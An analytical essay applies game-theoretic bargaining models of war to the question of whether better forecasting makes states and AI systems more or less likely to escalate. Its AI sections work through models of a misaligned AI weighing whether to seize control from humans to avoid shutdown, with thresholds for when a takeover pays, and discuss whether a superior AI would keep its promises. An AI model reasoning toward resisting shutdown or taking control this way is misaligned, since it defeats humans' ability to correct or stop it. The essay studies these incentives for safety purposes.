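# Does better prediction make agents more or less likely to escalate?

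## The claim and the bargaining model used to test it

Escalation is a move to a more dangerous or more coercive action in a dispute. A government escalates when it follows a protest with a threat, or a threat with troops on the border. Before each step, its leaders have to guess who would win a fight, what the other side will do next, and whether waiting would leave them stronger or weaker. An AI system that advises such leaders, or that pursues its own aims against resistance, has to make the same guesses. Some agents guess far better than others, and it matters whether the better guessers are more careful or bolder. Political scientists and economists have argued over parts of this question for decades, mostly in work on the causes of war, and much of their work since 1995 builds on one small model of bargaining.

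### The strong form of the claim

The case for expecting restraint starts from the fact that war is wasteful. It kills people, wrecks property and uses up money, and it ends with some division of whatever the two sides fought over. They could have agreed to that division at the start and kept what the war destroyed. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the economic theory of conflict, gives the example of Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

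If fighting is wasteful, people who fight must have made a mistake, and the obvious one is misjudging how the fight will go. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made a similar argument in *The Causes of War* (1973), writing that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". He compared diplomats negotiating a concession to merchants, who sometimes can't make a sale because the buyer's and seller's prices are too far apart.

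Judging strength in Blainey's sense already involves prediction. An essay from the Hoover Institution lists the seven factors that go into it, including how well an army could fight where the war would take place, how outside nations would behave, and whether the economy could bear the kind of war that leaders have in mind. None of these is easy to observe in peacetime. Blainey thought that people could measure power with some objectivity only at the end of a war. On this view, the two sides learn by fighting what they could have learned beforehand from a good forecast, and a good enough forecast would make the war pointless.

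In online debates about advanced AI, some people make a strong form of the argument. They say that sufficiently rational agents will never go to war, because they will agree on how the war would go and divide resources accordingly. If discussion does not bring agreement, the agents could simulate the war, or fight it in a small part of the territory, and commit beforehand to accepting the result. On this view, better predictions should bring agents closer to agreement and so make them less likely to fight.

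### A fight as a costly lottery

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, stated the argument from waste precisely enough to test. In the model, two sides, A and B, can divide a prize worth 1 in any proportion. Let x be A's share, so that B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins. On average, A therefore gets p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA from fighting, and B gets 1 − p − cB.

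A prefers a deal to a fight if its share, x, is more than p − cA. B prefers the deal if its share, 1 − x, is more than 1 − p − cB, which means that x is less than p + cB. Every division between p − cA and p + cB therefore leaves both sides better off than fighting. These divisions form the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the fight, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting has any cost.

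Suppose that A and B are disputing a prize worth 1, that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The fight is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. These values add up to only 0.8 because the fight would destroy 0.2. Both sides would therefore do better with a deal that gives A any share between 0.5 and 0.7 than with a fight.

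| A's share | B's share | A's gain over fighting | B's gain over fighting | Do both prefer the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.25 | No, A would rather fight |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.05 | +0.15 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.10 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | +0.15 | +0.05 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.05 | No, B would rather fight |

A's strength determines where the range lies but not how wide it is. With p = 0.3, the range runs from 0.2 to 0.4, the same width as before. So "A was strong enough to gain by attacking" does not explain a war. If p is 0.6 again and A holds only 0.3 of the prize today, A would gain by fighting, because it can expect 0.5. But B can expect only 0.3 from a fight, so it would do better to raise A's share to 0.55 and keep 0.45. Fearon complained that earlier writers explained why a fight could look attractive without asking what kept the two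 sides from a deal both would prefer.

The cost terms measure the cost of fighting relative to the value of the prize. A fight that would cost A $10 million has cA = 0.1 if the prize is worth $100 million to A, and cA = 0.5 if the prize is worth $20 million. An agent that values the prize highly can therefore have a low cost term even if it expects heavy losses.

The result also rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is a true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. The second is that each side likes getting 0.6 of the prize for certain at least as much as a 60 per cent chance of getting all of it. Dislike of risk widens the bargaining range, and only a leader with something like a compulsive gambler's taste for risk would narrow it (Fearon thought Hitler a possible case). The third is that the prize can be divided. Fearon thought that money or concessions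 elsewhere can usually compensate a side that gives up something that seems indivisible, such as a throne. Powell (2006) argues that the trouble with indivisible prizes is actually that neither side can rely on the other to keep a bargain.

The model also assumes that each state acts as a single person who enjoys the gains of war and bears its costs, but leaders often don't bear those costs. A reader of *AI prediction services and risks of war*, a blog post that applies the model to forecasting tools, objected that a dictator may start a war to quiet dissent at home and may profit from it even in defeat, and the post's author largely agreed. In the model, such a leader has a negative cost of war. If fighting were worth 0.25 to A's leader whatever the result, the least A would accept would rise to 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, while the most B would concede would stay at 0.7. Even with a perfect forecast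 of the war, there would be no settlement both sides would accept.

### Why a deal can still fail

The arithmetic shows that a good deal exists. The strong form of the claim holds only if the two sides also find the deal, accept it and keep it.

Suppose both sides know that p is 0.6 and neither expects it to change. A mediator proposes that A take 0.6 and B take 0.4. Each side then avoids its own costs of fighting, so both accept even if they keep those costs secret. Baliga and Sjöström report this result, and add that if neither side would gain by striking first, the division doesn't need a binding treaty, because each side prefers its share to a war. The result is correct and very nearly the strong form of the claim, but it requires a shared estimate, steady power, no advantage in surprise and somebody to propose the split.

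In the version without a mediator, A moves first. A seizes some share of the prize, and B either accepts the loss or fights. B knows what a fight would cost it, but A does not. This is private information, which is anything one side knows about its own strength, costs or resolve that the other does not. Seizing more gives A a larger share if B accepts, but makes B more likely to fight. Fearon proved that under broad conditions, as long as A's own costs are not too high, the best share for A to seize carries some risk of war, even though both sides agree exactly on p.

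A would learn nothing by asking B, because B gains by claiming to be ready to fight over anything, whether or not that is true. German leaders received accurate warnings of this sort in July 1914. Fearon recounts that Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia could not accept Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to the German ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have used the same words if it had been bluffing, and the warning had little effect in Berlin. States can make their claims more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such steps are themselves escalation and risk war.

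Fearon's other main reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands alone were hardly worth a war to the Finns, but they worried that Stalin would use the new position to press for more, and he had no way to commit himself not to. Finland refused, and the Winter War followed. A better forecast of the fighting would not have solved this problem, although bluffing seems to have complicated the talks as well. The commitment problem also explains preventive attacks, in which a side fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

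Private information about costs and the commitment problem can each lead to war even when the two sides agree completely about their relative strength. Fearon directly corrects Blainey by showing that disagreement about strength is a possible cause of war but not a necessary one. The strong form of the claim makes the same mistake as Blainey, because it assumes that predicting who would win settles everything else the two sides need to know or trust.

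AI researchers have adopted the same framework. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends it to AGIs (AI systems with broadly human abilities). It argues that, implausible edge cases aside, agents that maximise expected value end up in wasteful conflict only under a few conditions, one of which is that an agent has private information it has reason to hide. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects both information failures and commitment problems to be especially likely between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard for people to measure and can increase suddenly.

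None of this predicts when a given war will start. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining a single outbreak to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Rivals can keep military secrets and distrust each other's promises for decades without fighting. An observer can still hope to judge whether better prediction would raise or lower the odds of war.

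### What counts as foresight

Foresight means accuracy in predicting something, and its effect on a dispute depends on what that something is.

Foresight of the outcome means knowing p accurately. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.9 when it is really 0.6. A will refuse any share below 0.8 and B will concede at most 0.7, so they can't reach a deal until somebody corrects A's estimate. In this case, the strong form of the claim about better prediction is correct.

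Foresight of the opponent's moves is how accurately A predicts what B will do if A takes, say, 0.65. B's response depends on its costs and resolve as well as on p, so A can know the military balance perfectly and still guess wrong. Blainey's examples include Frederick the Great, who apparently expected no war when he marched into Austrian Silesia in 1740 but had to fight a hard one.

Foresight of future power is accuracy in predicting how p will change. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russian military power would grow over the coming years. Whether or not they were right, that belief did not help them predict whether Britain would fight that August.

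Patience differs from all of these. It is how much an agent values later rewards, which economists write as a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9 per year, a reward of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today. With a factor of 0.5, a loss of 1 ten years from now counts as about 0.001, so an agent could predict exactly when it will decline and still do nothing about it. In the multi-period version of Fearon's model, later power and the discount factor are separate quantities, and it would be a mistake to infer an agent's patience from its forecasting skill.

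Foresight also differs from confidence, since an agent can be confident and wrong. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often that person is right. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance, about 60 per cent happen. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, gave Japan an even chance of winning, and only if it attacked at once. Japan attacked, despite being the better-informed and less confident side.

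### Three results to measure

"More likely to escalate" is also ambiguous. Better prediction may change how far an agent escalates, how often it fights, and how much damage follows, and these do not necessarily rise or fall together.

A small extension of the running example shows two of them moving in opposite directions. Let A move first again, with p = 0.6 and cA = 0.1. B's cost of fighting could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely, and only B knows which it is. If A takes a share of 0.6 + d, B fights whenever its cost is below d, which happens with probability 5d. A gets 0.5 on average from a fight and 0.6 + d if B gives way, so A can expect

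5d × 0.5 + (1 − 5d) × (0.6 + d) = 0.6 + 0.5d − 5d².

This is largest at d = 0.05. A takes 0.65, and B fights one time in four.

If A can perfectly predict B's response, it takes 0.6 plus exactly the damage a fight would do to B, or 0.7 on average. B has nothing to gain by resisting, so it always gives way. The risk of war falls from 25 per cent to zero, but A takes more on average. A's expected return rises from about 0.61 to 0.70, and B's falls from about 0.36 to 0.30. Someone who counted only wars would conclude that prediction had restrained A, even though it left B worse off.

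Total damage depends on how often fights happen and how much each one destroys. Two fights that destroy 1.5 each do more damage in total (3) than ten that destroy 0.2 each (2). The reason for a war also affects its length. Sides that fight because they misjudge each other's strength learn the truth by fighting, and can settle early if they can trust a settlement. A war tends to last longer when it starts because neither side can rely on the other's promises, and it then continues until one side wins or the losses become unbearable. A forecast that prevents wars of misjudgement could therefore reduce the number of wars while making the remaining ones longer and more destructive on average.

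Knowing who would win a war does not give the two sides a shared limit on how they fight it. Goldstein points out that enemies who spare cities or stay within certain borders do so because both can see the same obvious stopping point, and that humans and AI systems could lack such points even if both wanted a limited war, because the AI systems may have no cities or territory.

### The order of the checks

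Someone judging a particular agent can start with the easiest case for the claim, an agent sure to win, and ask whether even that agent would gain from a deal. The next questions are whether both sides have the forecast or only one, how much uncertainty it leaves, and whether it shows one side losing power. They can then ask whether uncertainty was keeping the agent cautious, as it may between nuclear powers, and how the other side will respond to being predictable. Finally, they can check their answer against the record of states and the behaviour of AI models in simulated crises.

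## Check whether a sure winner still gains from a deal

A state or an AI system that knows it would win a fight and take the whole prize can still gain by settling for part of it, because it would suffer losses in the fight. In the bargaining model, the room for a deal comes entirely from the losses of fighting, so it remains even when the winner is certain. Better prediction therefore need not embolden every agent strong enough to be sure of winning.

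### What a certain victory costs

Suppose A is certain to beat B (p = 1), but a fight would still inflict losses of 0.1 on each of them. Fighting is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to A and −0.1 to B, which would also lose the prize. If B gives up the prize without resisting, A gets 1 and B gets 0. Both are better off by 0.1 than if they fought, so even a sure winner gains from a deal.

The deal heavily favors A. A will not accept less than 0.9 of the prize, so B can keep at most a tenth, and B would rather hand over all of it than fight. If A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, A takes everything. In the model this is still a successful bargain because both sides avoid the losses of war, even though B has in effect surrendered.

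A stops gaining from a deal only when it can win without losses. If A's losses from fighting equal 0.05 of the prize's value, A will accept any share above 0.95, and if they equal 0.01, any share above 0.99. With no losses, A gets 1 by fighting and can't get more than 1 from B, so it gains nothing by negotiating unless B can offer something besides the prize. B would still rather surrender than fight, but A would no longer care which happened.

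These examples change the cost of winning but keep A's chance of winning the same. In practice, the two probably change together. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems roughly as powerful as humans, because he thinks bargaining models don't apply when one side is vastly more powerful, as when people step on ant-hills. He writes that "the costs of conflict decrease as disparities in power approach the limit". If A's cost is always a quarter of B's chance of winning, it is 0.1 when p is 0.6, as in the original example, and falls to zero when p is 1.

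| A's chance of winning | Most B can keep if A's cost stays at 0.1 | Most B can keep if A's cost shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Goldstein is surely right about ants, but war can also damage the thing a powerful agent wants. In his version of the bargaining model, war destroys a fraction of the prize. If it destroys a fifth, a sure winner ends up with only four fifths of the prize, even if it loses none of its own forces. B may be far too weak to win but still able to wreck the factories or power stations that A wants. So an agent that only wants B out of the way has less reason to negotiate than an equally strong one that wants B's economy in working order.

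A's certainty also has to be correct. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile, which in effect puts the human chance of victory at 1. If an AI system is equally sure it would win, each side demands at least 0.9 of the prize. No division can satisfy both until a better forecast corrects at least one side's estimate.

### An AI agent that can comply or confront

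*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that really is sure to win. An AI system works under human control and receives a reward of 1 at each time step while it runs. At each step, the humans permanently shut it down with probability h. (Saklakov writes this probability as p, which here already means A's chance of winning a fight.) The AI can keep working under that risk, or it can confront the humans by removing their control. Confrontation always succeeds. The AI gives up its reward for that step and loses a one-off amount C, then collects its reward at every later step with no risk of shutdown.

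The AI weighs later rewards by a discount factor γ. If it complies, the chance that it is still running after t steps is (1 − h)^t, so complying is worth

1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

If it confronts the humans at once, it can expect

γ + γ² + γ³ + … − C = γ / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, complying is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. Confronting is worth 0.99 / 0.01 − C, or 99 − C. The AI therefore does better by confronting whenever C is less than 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. It would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, because the risk adds up. An AI that complies has only about a 37 per cent chance of still running after 100 steps.

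Less patient agents will accept much smaller losses to win a confrontation. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 10 per cent per step, an AI gains from confrontation only if its losses from the fight are below about 3.7. With a discount factor of 0.5, an AI would comply even at a shutdown risk of 50 per cent per step, because complying is worth 1.33 and a takeover without losses is worth only 1. If the risk is one per cent per step and a takeover involves no losses, the AI gains from confrontation only if its discount factor is above about 0.91.

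The agent in these calculations is misaligned, which in Saklakov's model means that its reward includes no penalty for harming people or taking power from them. An aligned agent's penalty would be so large that it would never confront anyone. Saklakov relies on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that in a broad class of settings the best plan for most goals avoids being switched off. He infers that a misaligned AI will almost always have an incentive to take over, but his own figures don't support a claim that strong. If C is 50, the patient AI in the main example does better by complying, because C outweighs its motive to avoid shutdown.

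### If the takeover can fail or the humans can offer something

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always works and that the humans have nothing to offer. His paper doesn't include the next two calculations, but both need only small changes to its formulas.

Suppose first that the takeover succeeds with probability q, and that failure is worth nothing because the humans shut the AI down immediately. Confronting is then worth 99q − C. This exceeds 50.25 only if q is above about 0.51 when C is zero, or about 0.71 when C is 20. So an AI with the patience and the one per cent risk that Saklakov assumes would not attempt a takeover with less than an even chance of success.

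When a takeover can fail, predicting its outcome more accurately can make an AI either more or less likely to attempt it. Suppose the attempt itself does not reduce the AI's payoff. An AI that has a 40 per cent chance of success but believes it has 70 per cent will confront the humans, because it expects a payoff of 69.3 when its true expected payoff is 39.6. An accurate forecast would restrain it. If the AI instead has a 70 per cent chance but believes it has 40 per cent, it will comply, and an accurate forecast would embolden it.

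In the next case, the takeover always succeeds, as in the original model, but the humans agree to shut the AI down only in much rarer circumstances, so h falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The value of complying rises to 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91, and the AI gains from a takeover only if its cost is less than about 8. The table gives the results for an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 at several levels of risk.

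| Shutdown risk per step | Value of complying | A sure takeover pays if it costs less than | A free takeover pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 89.8 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 48.75 | 51% |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 99.0 | It never pays | It never pays |

When the risk is one in ten thousand, the AI loses more by missing one step's reward than it gains in safety. It therefore complies, even though it is certain to win and winning has no other downside.

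The table also shows the difference between patience and foresight. Saklakov calls an agent with a high discount factor "far-sighted", but such an agent is only patient and may still predict badly. Suppose that a takeover would cost 20 and that the true shutdown risk is 0.001. Complying is then worth 91 and confronting 79, but an AI that wrongly puts the risk at 0.01 will value complying at about 50 and confront the humans. Predicting the humans' behavior more accurately would lead this AI to comply, without changing its patience. If the true risk is 0.01 and the AI wrongly puts it at 0.001, better prediction would instead lead it to confront them.

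Saklakov also considers the humans' choice between trusting the AI and shutting it down before it acts. If the AI would lose nothing by confronting them, and both sides know this, he argues that peace can't last. The AI would exploit their trust, so the humans would strike first, and the AI would expect that and fight. But he calculates the AI's incentive using a fixed shutdown risk, h, even when the humans choose to trust it. If trust meant never shutting the AI down, h would be zero, complying would be worth 100, and the AI would prefer that to a takeover worth at most 99. His prediction of conflict therefore holds only if the humans can't commit to leaving the AI running. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes this conflict a commitment problem, caused only partly by the AI's certainty of winning.

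In another respect, the model makes peace look too easy. The AI earns 1 per step both before and after the takeover, so it gains only safety from shutdown. An AI that could use the humans' resources would gain more, so a promise to leave it running might not be enough to prevent a takeover. If its reward rose to 2 per step, a takeover would be worth 198 − C, where C is the reward it loses by taking over. A perfect guarantee against shutdown would be worth only 100, so the AI would still prefer a takeover unless C were more than 98.

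In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these drives are less dangerous in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. A lower chance of success also weakens the AI's motive to fight instead of cooperating. Shulman argues that the likelihood of aggression depends mainly on how the AI's expected value from cooperation compares with what it would get if aggression succeeded or failed.

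If cooperation is worth K, success S and failure F, aggression pays when qS + (1 − q)F is greater than K, or

q > (K − F) / (S − F).

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0. An AI that gets 60 by cooperating needs a better than 60 per cent chance of winning before it will attack, and one that gets 95 needs a better than 95 per cent chance. Shulman suggested two ways to raise this threshold if nobody can build reliably safe AI systems. Developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and humans could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get from a successful attack. An AI that wants a modest amount of computing power may get nearly all it wants without a fight, but one that wants as much as possible may get only 1 by cooperating and so attack even with a 2 per cent chance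 of winning.

If an agent is certain to win, q is 1 and the value of failure no longer matters, so threatening to make defeat worse won't change its decision. It can still prefer to cooperate, but only if the gap between S and K is smaller than what it would give up to win.

### Trade as a reason for peace

One way to narrow that gap is to give the stronger side something it would lose if it fought and won. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose doing this by giving AI systems with human-level abilities the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. They base their case on human safety and take no position on whether AI systems are conscious.

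They begin with the incentives under present law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would do better to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can't achieve its goals if the company replaces it, so it has a reason to resist. The company benefits from replacing it, but most of the risk of retaliation falls on everybody else. Humans can't deter the AI by threatening to punish it, because it already expects them to switch it off.

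Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. Suppose that A and B each get 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A does better by attacking whether B stays peaceful (5 rather than 3) or attacks (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both attack.

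Salib and Goldstein think a promise not to switch AI systems off wouldn't solve the problem. Whatever the AI gained from it, the humans would lose, and they might withdraw it when a better system came along. A contract not to destroy each other would fail too, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. They think a very large number of small bargains is more promising. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange leaves both sides a little better off, and a side that destroys its partner loses all the later exchanges.

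In the running example, the prospect of trade can restrain even a sure winner. Suppose that A can get 0.9 by fighting, that peace leaves it with 0.6 of the prize, and that trade with B brings it another 0.01 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trade is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 in total, so peace is worth 1.6 and A keeps the peace. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trade is worth only 0.1, so peace is worth 0.7 and A attacks. Patience makes A more likely to keep the peace because peace brings future trade, whereas in Saklakov's model it makes the AI more likely to confront the humans, because complying means a growing risk of shutdown. Patience alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent will be peaceful.

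Trade doesn't guarantee peace in Salib and Goldstein's model. If peace with trade is worth 10 in the earlier game and attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5, each side does better by staying peaceful if it expects the other to, but better by attacking if it expects an attack. They argue that much higher returns from cooperation make peace the more likely result, and that granting the rights would also help, by showing the AI that humans intend to cooperate. They are less confident when the returns are closer together or when one side doubts that the other is rational.

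Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a party gains by leaving some work to others, even if they do it worse, when its own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, an AI wants to find prime numbers and people maintain its servers. If doing the maintenance itself would take computing power that could produce primes worth 100 to it, and people will do the job for 10, the AI gains 90 by hiring them, however much better it would be at maintenance. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI will always have a better use for its computing power than maintenance.

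An AI that is sure to win gains from keeping people alive to trade with only if they use little of whatever it is short of. Salib and Goldstein state this condition, which is hard to meet. If keeping people alive takes energy that would earn the AI 150, and hiring them saves it 90, it loses 60 by keeping them alive. Comparative advantage shows only that the AI gains by trading with people who are there anyway, and an AI that is certain to win can choose whether to keep them there.

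Salib and Goldstein largely accept this limit. They aim their proposal at AI systems of moderate power, which might win a conflict with humans but would run a serious risk in trying. They say today's systems are less powerful than that because humans can turn them off. A far more powerful system might need nothing from humans and face no danger in attacking them. They expect many systems that seem extraordinarily powerful to still count as moderate because of comparative advantage, but they concede that the rights would do little good once that advantage ran out. They would also deny AI systems a general right to privacy, since hidden abilities make it harder for humans and AI systems to agree on who would win.

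### Whether a far stronger party keeps its promises

Trade gives the stronger side a reason to behave well only as long as it wants the next exchange. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website accompanying a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers what happens once that reason is gone, using the example of a young AI that humans could still shut down. They offer to let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if it promises to use a good part of the universe's resources for a future people would like. The essay argues that humans should refuse because the AI would break its promise.

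Its first argument is that the AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for their own sake. People who deal with the same partners repeatedly benefit from a reputation for honesty. Evolution had no easy way to make them honest only when their reputation was at stake, so it gave them a general dislike of cheating, which sometimes makes them keep promises that no longer benefit them. AI developers use a different process, which is unlikely to produce that dislike. A superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promise either, because humans could no longer punish it.

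Human history offers some support for this, even though humans have a sense of honour. If Anyone Builds It cites the European settlers who made treaties with Native American tribes, then drove them off the land once the tribes could no longer resist. In Bengal, the East India Company offered to make the military commander Mir Jafar the ruler, but soon ruled Bengal itself. The essay also gives counterexamples, including rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters. These examples show that great differences in power make promises less reliable, but they don't show how often an AI would break one.

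Even if the AI could bind its future self, humans would still have to tell a binding promise from a lie or an honest mistake. The essay compares them to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so a buyer who can't inspect it should buy only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to work. Dishonest sellers who notice this will offer broken cars, and honest sellers then lose business too. An AI that would have kept its promise can miss out on a good deal in the same way.

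Humans, the weaker side here, cannot predict how a young AI would behave after it became a superintelligence. If they could, they could refuse to release one that would cheat, and an AI that wanted to be released would then have a reason to be the kind that keeps its word. According to the essay, two superintelligences might inspect each other well enough to make such conditional commitments, but humans are nowhere near able to do the same with an AI. Weaker AI systems may keep their deals, according to the essay, but these deals probably would not bind the much more capable systems they turn into, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

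This is a strong argument against accepting a promise that the AI has to keep only after humans have lost all their leverage. It is weaker against a deal that the AI would lose more by breaking than by keeping. Suppose again that p = 1, and that A lets B keep 0.05 of the prize. If A would lose 0.1 in the fight to take that share, A will leave it alone, even if it doesn't care about keeping promises. But if the deal requires B to disarm first, and A can then take the share while losing only 0.01, A will take it. B therefore needs to know how much A would lose by breaking the deal, both now and later.

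Salib and Goldstein disagree with If Anyone Builds It mainly about how long humans will have something that a much more capable AI would rather trade for than take. Goldstein's separate argument that AI systems will keep growing stronger is a reason to think this period could be short. The two sides are otherwise closer than they look, since Salib and Goldstein don't expect an AI to honour a single grand bargain, and If Anyone Builds It doesn't deny that agents cooperate when they expect to meet again and can punish each other.

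### What terms the weaker side could get

A deal can hold and still be a poor one for humans. In the example with p = 1, B can never keep more than A would lose by fighting, because A can take everything else by force. Likewise, humans facing an AI that was certain to win could get at most what the AI would lose by fighting them, plus the value of their future work to it. If that total were 0.01 per cent of the world's resources, they could get no more than that.

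A very small share of the economy might be enough for people once the economy is much larger, but they would first have to live through the years when the AI is still short of land, energy and materials. If an AI made the economy ten thousand times as large as it is today, 0.01 per cent of it would equal everything that people have now. But housing all eight billion people at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 per square kilometre, would take about 6 million square kilometres. That is about 4 per cent of the world's land, 400 times a 0.01 per cent share, and it leaves no room for farms, which now take up about a third of the land.

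Humans could try to get better terms by threatening to destroy things the AI wants. The AI would then lose more by fighting, so it would have reason to offer them a larger share. But humans depend on many of the same power stations, factories and land, so carrying out the threat would hurt them badly, and the AI might not believe they would do it.

Even so, a sure winner that would lose something by fighting has a reason not to offer too little. B surrenders at p = 1 only because it gets 0 by surrendering and −0.1 by fighting. If surrender meant destruction, B might have nothing to lose by resisting, and A would lose 0.1 in a war it could have avoided by leaving B less than 0.1. The same applies when humans are the stronger side, since an AI that expects them to switch it off whatever it does has no reason to give way.

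## Check whether both sides have the forecast

When A was certain to win, B gave way because it knew this too. If only A has the forecast, B may see no reason to give way. Whether the two sides can reach a deal depends on how far apart their estimates are, and a better forecast for one side can widen or narrow that gap.

### How much disagreement a deal can survive

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. Each would still lose 0.1 by fighting. A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a fight, so it wants at least 0.7 of the prize. B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will leave A at most 0.5, and no division satisfies both.

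In general, A demands at least its own estimate of p minus cA, and B concedes at most its own estimate of p plus cB. A deal is possible only if

A's estimate − B's estimate ≤ cA + cB.

In the example, the estimates differ by 0.4, and the two sides would lose a total of 0.2 by fighting. If each side would lose 0.25 instead, they could agree on any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65. So a disagreement that would start a war when the expected losses are small may be harmless when they are very large.

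Political scientists call this situation mutual optimism. Both sides expect to do well in a fight, and their estimates can't both be right. This can prevent a deal even when one side expects to lose. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.45 and B puts A's chance at 0.2, A wants at least 0.35 and B will concede at most 0.3, so they can't agree.

A forecast removes the disagreement if both sides believe it, but if only one side sees it, the other side's error remains and the forecast can rule out a deal that was possible before. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.8, but A believes it is 0.5 and B believes it is 0.4.

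| Who sees the forecast | A wants at least | B concedes at most | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Only A | 0.7 | 0.5 | No |
| Only B | 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Both sides | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |

Both sides start out underestimating A, and their errors nearly cancel out. If only A's error is corrected, A is right about the war but can't get a deal, because the other side still underestimates A.

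The table assumes that B learns nothing when A changes its mind. But if A suddenly refuses a share it would have taken last week, B may well wonder what A has found out. The academic dispute over mutual optimism is largely about how much the two sides learn this way, and whether they learn it in time.

### Whether two rational sides can both be optimistic

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism can't cause war between rational opponents, because each would learn from the other's willingness to fight. In their opening example, Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide at the same time whether to play. If both agree, the higher number wins 1, the lower loses 1, and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

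A player who thinks only about their own die will play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with those numbers, the best Alice can do with a 4 is tie, so she should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob reasons the same way, so a 5 can't win either. That leaves the 6, but two sixes tie and both players would pay the fee for nothing, so neither plays, whatever they roll.

The theorem extends this reasoning to war. It assumes that fighting causes losses, that both sides can see when a war is about to start, and that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information (economists call this a common prior). It also assumes that war requires both sides' consent, so either can choose a peaceful settlement instead.

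The proof takes all the situations in which the two sides would fight. Let P be A's average chance of winning across those situations, and R the average share that A would get from the settlement. Take cA and cB as averages too. A is willing to fight only if P − cA is at least R. B is willing only if (1 − P) − cB is at least 1 − R. Adding the two conditions gives

1 − cA − cB ≥ 1,

which is impossible if fighting costs anything. The common prior matters because it makes both sides give the same weight to each situation. The theorem also holds for some sides that reason badly, such as leaders who ignore bad news.

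If the theorem's assumptions hold, A and B can't both knowingly go to war while A believes 0.8 and B believes 0.4. Each should take the other's readiness to fight as evidence that it has overestimated its own chances.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply with the standard bargaining model, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. In the running example, suppose that A doesn't know whether B is strong or weak, but B does. A would beat a strong B with probability 0.4 and a weak B with probability 0.8. A strong B will therefore let A have up to 0.5, and a weak B will let it have up to 0.9. A can take 0.5, which B accepts either way, or 0.9, which only a weak B accepts. If B is strong with probability q, taking 0.9 brings A an average of

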